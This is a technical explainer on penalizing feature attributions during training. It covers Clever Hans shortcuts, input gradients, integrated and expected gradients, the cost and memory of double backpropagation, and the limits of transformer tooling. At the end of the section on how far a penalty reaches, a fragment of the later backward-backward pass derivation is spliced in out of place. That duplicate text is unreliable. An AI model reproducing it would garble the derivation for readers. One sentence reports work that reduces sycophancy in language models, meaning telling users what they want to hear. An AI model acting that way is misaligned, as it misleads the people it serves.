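# Differentiating through attributions during training: double backpropagation, its cost and its approximations

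## Attributions as part of the training loss

A feature's attribution is a number that expresses how much that part of the input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. An attribution penalty is a term in the training loss that depends on these attributions. Ordinary training considers only whether the model's answers are right, so a model can score well by relying on something irrelevant that happens to accompany the right answer. An attribution penalty lets the developer discourage this. Most attributions are derivatives, so minimizing the penalty requires double backpropagation, which means differentiating a second time, through the computation that produced the derivative.

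A horse classifier shows why such a penalty is useful. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection, carried a source tag. A classifier using Fisher vectors, an older technique, had excellent benchmark accuracy but relied mainly on that tag. When they cut the tag out, the evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted it onto a photo of a Ferrari, the answer changed from car to horse. The deep network they also tested responded to the horse and rider instead, but other deep networks have the same weakness. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) that CLIP, a network that learns from captioned images, relied on a logo in the corner of garbage-truck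 photos. When they put the logo on every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable parameters, written θ. The forward pass computes its output layer by layer, with each layer taking weighted sums of its inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The classic choice is ReLU, which returns its input u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU are now the design norm, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), but many vision networks still use ReLU, and it is by far the easiest case to work through by hand.

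A classifier's last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual task loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class.

The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. This yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter at once, and the optimizer moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this over many small batches of data. The chain rule can also be applied from the output back to the input, which gives the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Attributions use these derivatives to measure how the output would respond if a pixel changed.

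### The penalized objective

Write L(θ) for the task loss and Φ(θ) for the attributions of all features on all training examples. Training with an attribution penalty means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\Phi(\theta)).$$

The function Ω reduces the attributions to a single number, which is larger when they look worse to the developer, and λ sets how much task performance to give up for a lower Ω. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call the added term an attribution prior and allow Ω to be any differentiable function of the attributions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use the same form of loss for image classifiers and for agents that click on screen elements. They compute attributions by masking regions of the image, which avoids the second differentiation.

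### Four ways to compute an attribution

Let f(x) be one output of the model, say the logit of one class. The simplest attribution is the input gradient,

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the change in the output per unit of a very small change in feature i. Multiplying by the feature's value gives gradient times input, $x_i\,g_i(x)$. In a linear model, where the output is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, this product is exactly feature i's term in the sum, which makes it a natural thing to try on a network too.

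The input gradient and gradient times input can both fail badly in a nonlinear model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 both attributions are 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. In this failure, called saturation, a feature that matters gets a zero gradient because the output is flat around the current input.

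Saturation is a bigger problem in a penalty than in an explanation. Suppose x in this example is the forbidden feature and the penalty is the square of its input gradient. At x = 2 the input gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero. The penalty's derivative with respect to every parameter is also zero, because the derivative of a square has the squared quantity as a factor. The penalty therefore has no effect on the parameter updates, even though the model still depends on x.

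Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is integrated gradients. It requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (for images, often a black picture), and it averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, multiplied by a distance of 2, so the attribution is 1. That equals the change in the output, and not by luck. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness,

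$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

As α grows, the point moves along the line, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the attributions sum to the total change in output. With only one feature, completeness rules out the failure above, because the attribution cannot be zero if the output changed. With many features, the guarantee is weaker, because it fixes only their attributions' sum, and positive and negative contributions can cancel.

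The method has two practical drawbacks. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, which is tolerable for explaining one prediction but very slow when repeated at every training step. The choice of baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so it gets zero attribution regardless of how the network uses it.

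Erion and colleagues' expected gradients address both by averaging over baselines from the training data D:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here U(0,1) means that α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Completeness still holds, with the model's average output across the baselines replacing its output at a single baseline. If the baselines in the example are 0 and 2 with equal probability, the attribution at x = 2 is the average of 1 and 0, or 1/2, which equals the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 1/2. Because the expression is an average over random draws, a training step can estimate it from a few draws, or even one.

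Attributions can also use features other than pixels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes outputs to a direction inside the network along which the activations (the numbers passing between layers) shift when some concept is present. The gradient along that direction replaces the input gradient, and the activation's coordinate along it replaces the feature value. Each of the four definitions has a version that uses these replacements.

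### Three penalties

The original use of the idea against shortcuts was the simplest. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had an annotator mark irrelevant features with a mask A, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature d should not matter for example n. Their penalty is the squared input gradient on the marked features:

$$\Omega_{\text{mask}} = \sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2.$$

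They differentiate the sum of the log-probabilities $\log \hat y_{nk}$ over the classes k, though they could also have used a logit. They shrink gradients on irrelevant features but don't try to enlarge them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and gradients far from the decision boundary should be small anyway.

Their clearest test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small ReLU network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Applying the penalty to the square's pixels raised test accuracy to the level reached on ordinary digits.

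The standard procedure of choosing the λ with the best accuracy on held-out data favors a model that uses the shortcut if the held-out data contain it too. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are roughly equal, which in most of their experiments meant a λ of 1,000. If λ is far larger than that, the task loss becomes negligible relative to the penalty and the model predicts no better than chance.

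Erion and colleagues wanted penalties that would not require anyone to say which features are bad. For images, they penalize differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\left|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\right| + \left|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\right|,$$

where $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j of image ℓ. Any single pixel may matter as much as it likes, provided that its neighbors matter about equally.

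For medical records, where a model that needs only a few measurements is cheaper to use, they borrow the Gini coefficient, the economists' measure of inequality. Let $\bar\phi_i$ be the average absolute attribution of feature i over the dataset, and p the number of features. The penalty is minus twice the Gini coefficient:

$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j|}{p\sum_i\bar\phi_i}.$$

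The penalty equals 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches −2 when one feature out of many has all the attribution, so minimizing it concentrates importance in a few features. Scaling every attribution by the same factor leaves the penalty unchanged, so the model cannot lower it by shrinking them all proportionally, as it could with a penalty on their total size.

### How far a penalty reaches

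A model can have a small masked penalty and still depend on the masked feature. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points in the plane and penalized its gradient along the vertical axis. The decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as intended, but it curved over the plane as a whole, so the model still depended on the vertical coordinate. The boundary straightened only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the parameters, which smooths the whole function. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) also points out that a developer can apply the mask only when the shortcut is an explicit input to the model.

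Recent studies report very different gains in accuracy from penalizing attributions. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, a large vision network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 2,066 images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Penalties on that direction at the network's last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found much smaller gains in accuracy when they penalized attributions in pixel space, mostly with plain input gradients. Agreement between the attributions and the outline of the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. They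 also chose λ by accuracy on images without the shortcut, so the 1.6 points is, if anything, an overestimate. The two studies differ in network, data and kind of attribution, so the gap can't safely be credited to any one of these. Still, Dembinsky and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat improved attributions as proof that the model has changed.

There is also a more mechanical reason for caution. The optimizer never handles the penalty as a formula. It follows a computed gradient, which by the chain rule should be

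$$\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial\theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial\phi_i}\,\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor follows directly from the definition of Ω. The second takes more computation because $\phi_i$ already contains a derivative with respect to the input, and this is the factor people approximate.

Both factors in gradient times input on an internal direction depend on the parameters, so training can make the product small either by reducing the output's sensitivity to the background or by removing the background from the activations. In Fel and colleagues' bird experiment, penalizing this product at the last layer led to removal, whereas penalizing the gradient alone left the background readable inside the network. A stop-gradient, which treats a computed quantity as a constant during differentiation, can block the second route by holding the activation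 factor fixed. At any given setting of the parameters, the penalty has the same value with or without the stop-gradient, and only the computed gradient differs. A falling penalty therefore doesn't show whether training is constraining the attribution the developer wrote down or the one whose gradient the software computes.

Since it reverses a reversal, it runs from the input up to the output. A tilde marks the derivative of Ω with respect to the quantity underneath:

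$$\tilde a_0 = u,\qquad \tilde d_j = W_j\,\tilde a_{j-1},\qquad \tilde a_j = \sigma'(z_j)\odot \tilde d_j.$$

Finally, the forward-backward pass backpropagates through the original forward pass, from L down to 1:

$$\tilde z_j = \sigma''(z_j)\odot a_j\odot \tilde d_j + \sigma'(z_j)\odot \tilde h_j,\qquad \tilde h_{j-1} = W_j^{\top}\tilde z_j.$$

The slopes σ′(z_j) in the backward pass depend on the forward pass, so differentiating the input gradient also requires backpropagating through the forward pass. A change in an early layer's parameters changes $z_j$, which changes the slope there and therefore the input gradient. If f is a logit, $\tilde h_L$ is zero and the signal comes only from the term with σ″, which vanishes for ReLU. If f is the loss, the backward pass starts from the predicted probabilities minus the label, which also depend on the parameters, and this adds a second source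 of signal at the output.

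## The second backward pass and what it costs

The exact derivative of an attribution with respect to the parameters comes from running backpropagation through a backward pass. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, named this double backpropagation, and their 1992 journal paper on it is the usual reference. They added the squared length of the loss's own input gradient to the loss. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, calls this the classical case. If ℓ is the task loss on one example x, the objective is

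$$\ell(x) + \lambda\left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\right\rVert^2.$$

Drucker and Le Cun used double backpropagation to improve generalization, reasoning that a small change in an image should change a character recognizer's output very little. *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* (Flake and Pearlmutter, 1999) compares the method with two older ones. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, which is the same as penalizing large derivatives in a linear model, but in a nonlinear network small parameters don't guarantee small derivatives. Training on noisy copies of the inputs also discourages large derivatives, but only through random samples, whereas double backpropagation penalizes the derivatives directly, without adding noise.

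### A matrix that nobody builds

Take a penalty Ω that depends on the input gradient g(x), and let u be the vector of derivatives ∂Ω/∂g, with one entry per input feature. For the squared length of g, for example, u is 2g. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,u.$$

Each entry in the matrix on the right is a mixed derivative, taken first with respect to an input feature and then with respect to a parameter. The matrix has a row for every parameter and a column for every input feature. VGG-16, an older image network, has about 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colors). For a single image, its mixed-derivative matrix would have about 21 trillion entries and fill 83 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

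Luckily, training needs only the product of this matrix with u. If u stays fixed at its current value, the product equals

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left[u^{\top} g(x)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so one reverse pass gives its derivative with respect to every parameter. Holding u fixed doesn't change the result, because the chain rule has already accounted for how Ω depends on g. The mixed-derivative matrix is one block of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of f with respect to its inputs and parameters. Double backpropagation multiplies by that block without constructing it.

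### Four passes through the network

Etmann treats the forward pass and the first backward pass as one network of twice the depth, an idea that goes back to Drucker and Le Cun. Ordinary backpropagation through this network produces the penalty's gradient, going first through the half that computed the input gradient and then through the half that computed the output.

For a network of L layers, the forward pass runs from j = 1 to L:

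$$z_j = W_j h_{j-1} + b_j,\qquad h_j = \sigma(z_j),\qquad h_0 = x.$$

Here W and b are the parameters and σ is the activation function. The last layer has no activation function, so its output is the vector of logits, and f is one of these logits.

The backward pass runs from L down to 1. It starts from a vector $a_L$ that has a 1 for the chosen logit and 0 elsewhere:

$$d_j = \sigma'(z_j)\odot a_j,\qquad a_{j-1} = W_j^{\top} d_j.$$

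The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vectors $a_j$ and $d_j$ are the derivatives of f with respect to $h_j$ and $z_j$, so the pass ends with $a_0 = g(x)$, the input gradient. The software can now evaluate the penalty and its derivative u.

Etmann calls the next one the backward-backward pass, because it backpropagates through the backward pass. Since it reverses a reversal, it runs from the input up to the output. A tilde marks the derivative of Ω with respect to the quantity underneath:

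$$\tilde a_0 = u,\qquad \tilde d_j = W_j\,\tilde a_{j-1},\qquad \tilde a_j = \sigma'(z_j)\odot \tilde d_j.$$

Finally, the forward-backward pass backpropagates through the original forward pass, from L down to 1:

$$\tilde z_j = \sigma''(z_j)\odot a_j\odot \tilde d_j + \sigma'(z_j)\odot \tilde h_j,\qquad \tilde h_{j-1} = W_j^{\top}\tilde z_j.$$

The second backward pass must continue through the original forward computation because the slopes $σ′(z_j)$ used in the first backward pass depend on it. A change in an early layer's parameters moves $z_j$, which alters the slope there and so the input gradient. If f is a logit, $\tilde h_L$ is zero and the only source of signal for this part of the pass is the term with σ″, which vanishes for ReLU. If f is the loss, the first backward pass starts from the predicted probabilities minus the label. The probabilities also depend on the parameters, which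 adds a second source of signal at the top.

The parameter gradients combine the results:

$$\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial W_j} = d_j\,\tilde a_{j-1}^{\top} + \tilde z_j\,h_{j-1}^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial b_j} = \tilde z_j.$$

The gradient for $W_j$ has two terms because the long network uses $W_j$ twice, once in the forward pass and once in the first backward pass. The bias appears only in the forward pass.

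A network with one hidden unit is small enough to check by hand. Let f(x) = w₂(w₁x)², where the activation function squares its input, with x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. The forward pass gives z₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and f = 3. The backward pass gives a₁ = 3, then d₁ = 2 × 3 = 6, then an input gradient of 6. The penalty is half the squared input gradient, so u = 6. The backward-backward pass gives $\tilde d_1 = 6$ and $\tilde a_1 = 12$. In the forward-backward pass, σ″ is 2, so $\tilde z_1 = 2 \times 3 \times 6 = 36$.

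The gradient for w₁ is therefore 6 × 6 + 36 × 1 = 72, and for w₂ it is 12. Direct differentiation gives the same values. The input gradient is 2w₂w₁²x, so the penalty is 2w₂²w₁⁴x², whose derivatives are 8w₂²w₁³x² = 72 and 4w₂w₁⁴x² = 12. Half of the gradient for w₁ came through the forward-backward pass, so software that skipped this pass would have returned 36.

### In code

Automatic differentiation does all of this without anyone writing out the recursion. In PyTorch, a widely used framework, a training step with a masked input-gradient penalty looks like this:

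```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
logits = model(x)
task = F.cross_entropy(logits, y)
score = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).sum()    # correct-class logits
g, = torch.autograd.grad(score, x, create_graph=True)
penalty = (mask * g).pow(2).sum() / len(x)
(task + lam * penalty).backward()
```

The argument `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the operations of the backward pass, so the last line can differentiate through them. With `retain_graph=True` instead, the code still runs and the penalty has the same value, but PyTorch treats g as a constant, so λ has no effect on the parameters.

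Summing the logits over the batch is safe as long as the examples don't influence one another, because each example's gradient then comes only from its own logit. Batch normalization in training mode violates this condition because it rescales each example using batch statistics.

### Forward mode for a single direction

Flake and Pearlmutter reached the same gradient by a different route. The number $u^{\top}g(x)$ is the rate at which f changes as the input moves along u, so they differentiate every equation of the forward and backward passes along u. This gives each existing variable a second one, its rate of change. After a normal forward and backward pass, their method computes these rates in a second forward pass and a second backward pass. The rates are exactly the quantities with tildes above, so the two methods do the same arithmetic. Flake and Pearlmutter put the total computation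 at a constant multiple of that needed for a normal gradient.

They tried it on a network with ten hidden tanh units and 100 training points, with target values only for the derivative. After about 100 iterations the network reproduced the derivative very accurately but the function poorly, as expected, since a derivative determines a function only up to a constant. In attribution training, too, the task loss has to set the level of the output.

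Forward mode is most useful when the developer knows the direction before the step begins. Tangent Prop, a method from 1992, made character recognizers insensitive to slight distortions of the image by penalizing the derivative along each distortion. A concept direction inside a network is another case. With such a direction v, the penalty needs no first backward pass:

```python
logits, change = torch.func.jvp(model, (x,), (v,))
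penalty = change.pow(2).sum() / len(x)
```

The function `jvp` returns the logits and the rate at which each changes along v, and an ordinary `backward()` on the total loss then computes the parameter gradients. This saves a negligible amount of computation for one logit but a lot for a thousand, because one forward-mode pass covers them all, whereas the reverse-mode code above would compute a separate input gradient for each. Reverse mode is better when the mask covers thousands of pixels, because forward mode would need a pass for every pixel, while reverse mode computes a logit's derivatives with respect to all of them at once.

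### Counting the matrix products

Etmann measures computation by counting the products of a vector with a layer's weight matrix or its transpose. These products take most of the time in most networks, especially convolutional ones. For a network with L layers, an ordinary training step needs L products in the forward pass and L − 1 in the backward pass, which can stop before reaching the input.

| Training objective | Products | With L = 50 |
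|---|---|---|
| Task loss alone | 2L − 1 | 99 |
| Task loss plus penalty on that loss's input gradient | 4L − 1 | 199 |
| Task loss plus penalty on another output's input gradient | 5L − 2 | 248 |
| The same, for a logit of a ReLU network | 4L − 1 | 199 |

In the classical case, the forward, backward and backward-backward passes take L products each and the forward-backward pass takes L − 1, for a total of 4L − 1. The task loss adds no products, because the penalty's first backward pass already computes the derivatives it needs. If the penalty differentiates some other output, Etmann adds a separate backward pass for the task loss, which takes another L − 1 products. A ReLU network with a penalty on a logit does not need the forward-backward pass, so its total is again 4L − 1.

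The general case takes a quarter more matrix products than the classical one only if the code differentiates the task loss and the penalty separately. The task loss's backward pass and the penalty's forward-backward pass both go down through the same layers and multiply by the same transposed matrices. Because multiplication by a matrix is linear, one can add the two signals at each layer and multiply once. The general case then takes 4L − 1 products, the same as the classical case, or 199 instead of 248. PyTorch does this automatically when the code calls `backward()` on the summed loss, since it adds up the gradients that arrive at a layer before moving on to the next.

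These figures exclude the products that form the weight gradients, such as $d_j\tilde a_{j-1}^{\top}$. In a fully connected layer, each takes as many multiplications as a forward product. Ordinary training requires one such product per layer, and training on the summed loss requires two. Including them gives 3L − 1 = 149 products without the penalty and 6L − 1 = 299 with it, so the ratio is still about two.

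The usual penalty that covers every output at once is the squared size of the full Jacobian, the table of derivatives of all C outputs with respect to all inputs. For a network with L layers, the naive method takes L + C(3L − 1) products, because each class needs its own backward, backward-backward and forward-backward pass. Etmann found that with ReLU-type activations, one forward-backward pass is enough for all classes. The pass is linear in its starting values, so one can add these up over the classes and run it once on the sum, which reduces the total to 2L − 1 + 2CL products. With 50 layers and 10 classes, the total falls by 29%, from 1,540 to 1,099. With 1,000 classes, it falls by almost a third. Peak memory stays about the same as for one class, because the algorithm deletes each class's intermediate results before starting the next.

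Etmann presents this only for activations without a second derivative, but the recursion above shows that the restriction is unnecessary. With a smooth activation, each class adds a term $\sigma''(z_j)\odot a_j\odot\tilde d_j$ at each layer. The factor σ″ is the same for every class, so a running sum of $a_j\odot\tilde d_j$ is enough, and it takes one extra vector per layer. Even so, training with a penalty over 1,000 classes takes about a thousand times as much computation.

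### What has to stay in memory

An ordinary backward pass uses $h_{j-1}$ and $z_j$ at every layer, so the forward pass has to store them. Double backpropagation also has to store $a_j$ and $d_j$ from the first backward pass, since the weight gradient contains $d_j$ and the term with σ″ contains $a_j$. Ordinary training can discard both once it moves down a layer. The memory for intermediate values should therefore roughly double, while the parameters and optimizer state take the same space as before.

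Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) write in *Interpretations are Useful* that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory required. They were arguing for a rival method, contextual decomposition, which avoids second derivatives. It splits each layer's activations into a part that comes from a chosen group of features and a part that comes from everything else, and carries both parts forward to the logits. The group's part of the logits is its attribution. Because this attribution is computed in a forward pass, a penalty on it needs only ordinary backpropagation, and Rieger and colleagues say the penalty takes only a small constant amount of extra memory.

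Rieger and colleagues' own measurements are less favorable to their penalty, which uses contextual decomposition. On Decoy MNIST, where a gray square in each training image indicates the digit's label, ordinary training peaked at 0.027 GB of GPU memory. Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty and expected gradients each took 0.046 GB, about 70% more, and contextual decomposition took 0.068 GB, about two and a half times the baseline. Rieger and colleagues warn that the ratios will change with the network and the batch size, and this network was tiny. Still, avoiding the second derivative doesn't guarantee that training will use less memory.

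Checkpointing can help when memory runs out. The software stores the activations of only a few layers and recomputes the others from the nearest stored layer when it needs them. In ordinary training, this adds roughly one more forward pass. Training with a penalty requires more recomputation, because three later passes use the slopes σ′(z_j) instead of one.

### Integrated gradients multiply the bill

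Integrated gradients average the input gradient over many points between the baseline and the input. Each point adds four passes through the network, or 4L − 1 products. With 50 layers, 20 points bring the total to 4,079 products per example, 41 times as many as ordinary training. At 300 points, the top of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues give, the total is 59,799, about 600 times as many.

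Memory grows about as fast if the software processes all the points as one big batch, since it must store the intermediate values for all of them. Making two sweeps over the points uses less memory but takes more time. The first sweep computes the integrated gradients without recording anything, which is enough to evaluate the penalty and its derivative with respect to each attribution. The second keeps those derivatives fixed and takes the points one at a time, adding each point's contribution to the parameter gradient and then freeing the memory. The result is exact and needs the memory of only one point, but by the same count it takes 299 products per point instead of 199, or about 50% more time.

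Liu and Avci (2019) report training times in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a small convolutional network to detect toxic comments on 95,692 examples from Wikipedia discussion pages, and penalized the integrated gradients of words such as "gay" so that the model wouldn't treat them as insults. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, ordinary training took 1 minute. The penalty raised this to 6 minutes with 10 points on the integration path and to 30 minutes with 50. Erion and colleagues cite the larger figure when they say integrated gradients can make training up to 30 times slower.

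Those times work out to 0.6 minutes per point. The observed slowdown is much smaller than the one expected from counting products, which is over 100 times for a two-layer network with 50 points. The most likely explanation is that such a small network leaves most of a V100 idle in ordinary training, so the GPU can process many path points in parallel in little extra time. A large network that already keeps the GPU busy should have a slowdown closer to the counted figure than to the factor of 30.

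Liu and Avci also saved some work with a stop-gradient. Their network represents each word by an embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers, and they treated the embeddings on the path as constants when differentiating the penalty. They did this for speed and because, they argued, differentiating the interpolation would break the axioms that integrated gradients satisfy. The second reason is hard to follow, because completeness, one of those axioms, is a property of the attributions' values, which a stop-gradient doesn't change. It does change which parameters the penalty can move directly. The embeddings still adapted through the task loss. The nearest neighbors of "gay" in the embedding space were mostly insults without the penalty and mostly unrelated words with it.

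The penalty lowered the model's toxicity probability for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and slightly raised accuracy on the ordinary test set, from 95.5% to 95.8%. Replacing every identity word with the same special token takes much less computation and did almost as well on a synthetic test of fairness. Its AUC (a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.930, compared with 0.952 for the penalty and 0.885 for the original model. But on real comments, the replacement lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752.

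### Frozen layers and the skin-cancer dispute

The sharpest disagreement about cost concerns one experiment. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign images contain a colorful patch and none of the cancerous ones do. Rieger and colleagues started from a VGG-16 pretrained to classify ordinary photographs and trained only its fully connected layers. On images without patches, contextual decomposition raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, and the input-gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75. They left out expected gradients, saying it was too slow and took too much memory.

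Some of the damage seen in the 0.75 may come from the training settings rather than the input-gradient penalty itself. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use batches of 16 images for the penalty, with a correspondingly small learning rate, and kept them from searching more widely for good settings.

Erion and colleagues reran the timing with the published code, but trained all of VGG-16. They used batches of 4 images, the most that contextual decomposition could fit on their GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti. Expected gradients processed more batches per second than contextual decomposition and used less memory, nearly matching the input-gradient penalty on both measures. They concluded that the reported advantage of contextual decomposition came from freezing the early layers and computing their outputs once in advance. They also suspected that Rieger and colleagues had drawn too many baselines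 per image.

The recursion explains why freezing layers helps contextual decomposition much more than it helps input gradients. The frozen layers' contextual decomposition of a given image never changes, so the software can compute it once and reuse it in every epoch. The input gradient changes because it depends on the trained layers above, and it must be propagated back through all the frozen layers to reach the pixels. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones. Fine-tuning the top three from stored features takes 5 products per example. Adding a penalty on the pixel gradient brings this to 50, with 16 in each of the first three passes and 2 in the last, which can stop at the frozen layers. Most of the additional products are in the convolutional layers, which are also the slow ones.

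When every layer is trainable, contextual decomposition has no speed advantage even in Rieger and colleagues' own measurements. On Decoy MNIST, an epoch took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the input-gradient penalty, 17.1 with contextual decomposition and 17.8 with expected gradients. The count for their four-layer network predicts that the input-gradient penalty slows training by a factor of 2.1, and the measured factor was 2.4. Expected gradients should be slower because it evaluates the network at a point between the input and a baseline, so it can't reuse the task loss's forward pass. Its predicted factor is 3.1, and the measured factor was 3.8.

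Each side is right about the experiment it ran. Erion and colleagues concede that contextual decomposition will probably be faster for fine-tuning part of a network when the penalty concerns only a few groups of features, if someone has written decomposition rules for all the network's layer types. It is impractical for penalizing each pixel separately, because it needs one forward pass per pixel.

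### Transformers

Most of these measurements come from small or old convolutional networks. The arithmetic is the same for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but software support is weaker. A framework can differentiate through a backward pass only if every operation in that pass has a derivative rule, and the fastest transformer code often includes operations without one.

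Attention is the main example. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes a weighted average over the other tokens, and a plain implementation stores a weight for every pair. For a text of 8,192 tokens and a layer with 32 attention heads, that is over two billion weights, or 4.3 GB per layer at two bytes each. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention process the pairs in blocks and never store the full table of weights. Their backward step is a second handwritten kernel. PyTorch's 2025 releases had no derivative rule for that kernel, so double backpropagation through it stopped with an error. Plain attention still works, but it has to store the full table, and the second differentiation adds more tables of the same size.

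The same releases also did not support double backpropagation through models compiled with `torch.compile`, which converts the forward and backward passes into optimized code in advance. Checkpointing was less of a problem, but the code above needs the version that PyTorch selects with `use_reentrant=False`, since the older version doesn't work with `torch.autograd.grad`. New releases can remove limitations like these, so testing a small model on the installed version can show whether a redesign is needed.

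An attribution penalty needs a product closely related to a Hessian-vector product. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) distinguishes four ways to compute a Hessian-vector product, since each of the two differentiations can run in forward or reverse mode. But forward mode needs its own derivative rules, which PyTorch's fused attention also lacked in 2025.

Penalizing the gradient with respect to the activations at layer m, instead of the input, avoids much of the trouble. The first backward pass can then stop at layer m, and the backward-backward pass can start there. The total is 2L − 1 + 2(L − m) products. With 50 layers and a penalty at layer 40, that is 119, about a fifth more than ordinary training. The layers below m need only one ordinary backward pass, so they can still use fused attention and compiled code.

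Fel and colleagues applied attribution penalties to internal activations in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to reduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Their work shows that penalizing attributions is feasible at that scale. It is weaker evidence that double backpropagation is feasible there, because their definition of attribution also includes methods that rerun the upper layers on altered activations, and those methods need only first derivatives.

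## Which second derivatives vanish in a ReLU network

The graph of a ReLU unit consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. A ReLU network's second derivatives with respect to its inputs therefore vanish away from the kinks. An attribution penalty can still train the network because training uses mixed derivatives with respect to inputs and parameters, many of which are not zero. For example, the linear model f(x) = wx has slope w, which is constant in x but changes with w.

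In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) kept a trained VGG-16 fixed and altered a picture, by amounts that people can hardly see, until its attribution map matched the map of a different picture. A photo of a dog, for example, ended up with the map of a cat. Gradient descent on the picture needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the input, and ReLU blocks it by making that derivative zero. They therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, and then tested the finished picture on the original network. An attribution penalty changes the parameters rather than the picture, so training doesn't face this obstacle. It still loses part of the signal, which is harmless for some penalties and serious for others.

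### Weights and gates

The slope of a ReLU unit at a given input is its gate: 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If $D_j$ is the diagonal matrix of the gates in layer j, the first backward pass amounts to one long product:

$$g(x) = W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots D_{L-1} W_L^{\top} a_L,$$

where $a_L$ selects the logit. Put differently, the gradient for feature i is a sum over all paths from that feature to the logit that pass only through units that are on. Each path contributes the product of its weights.

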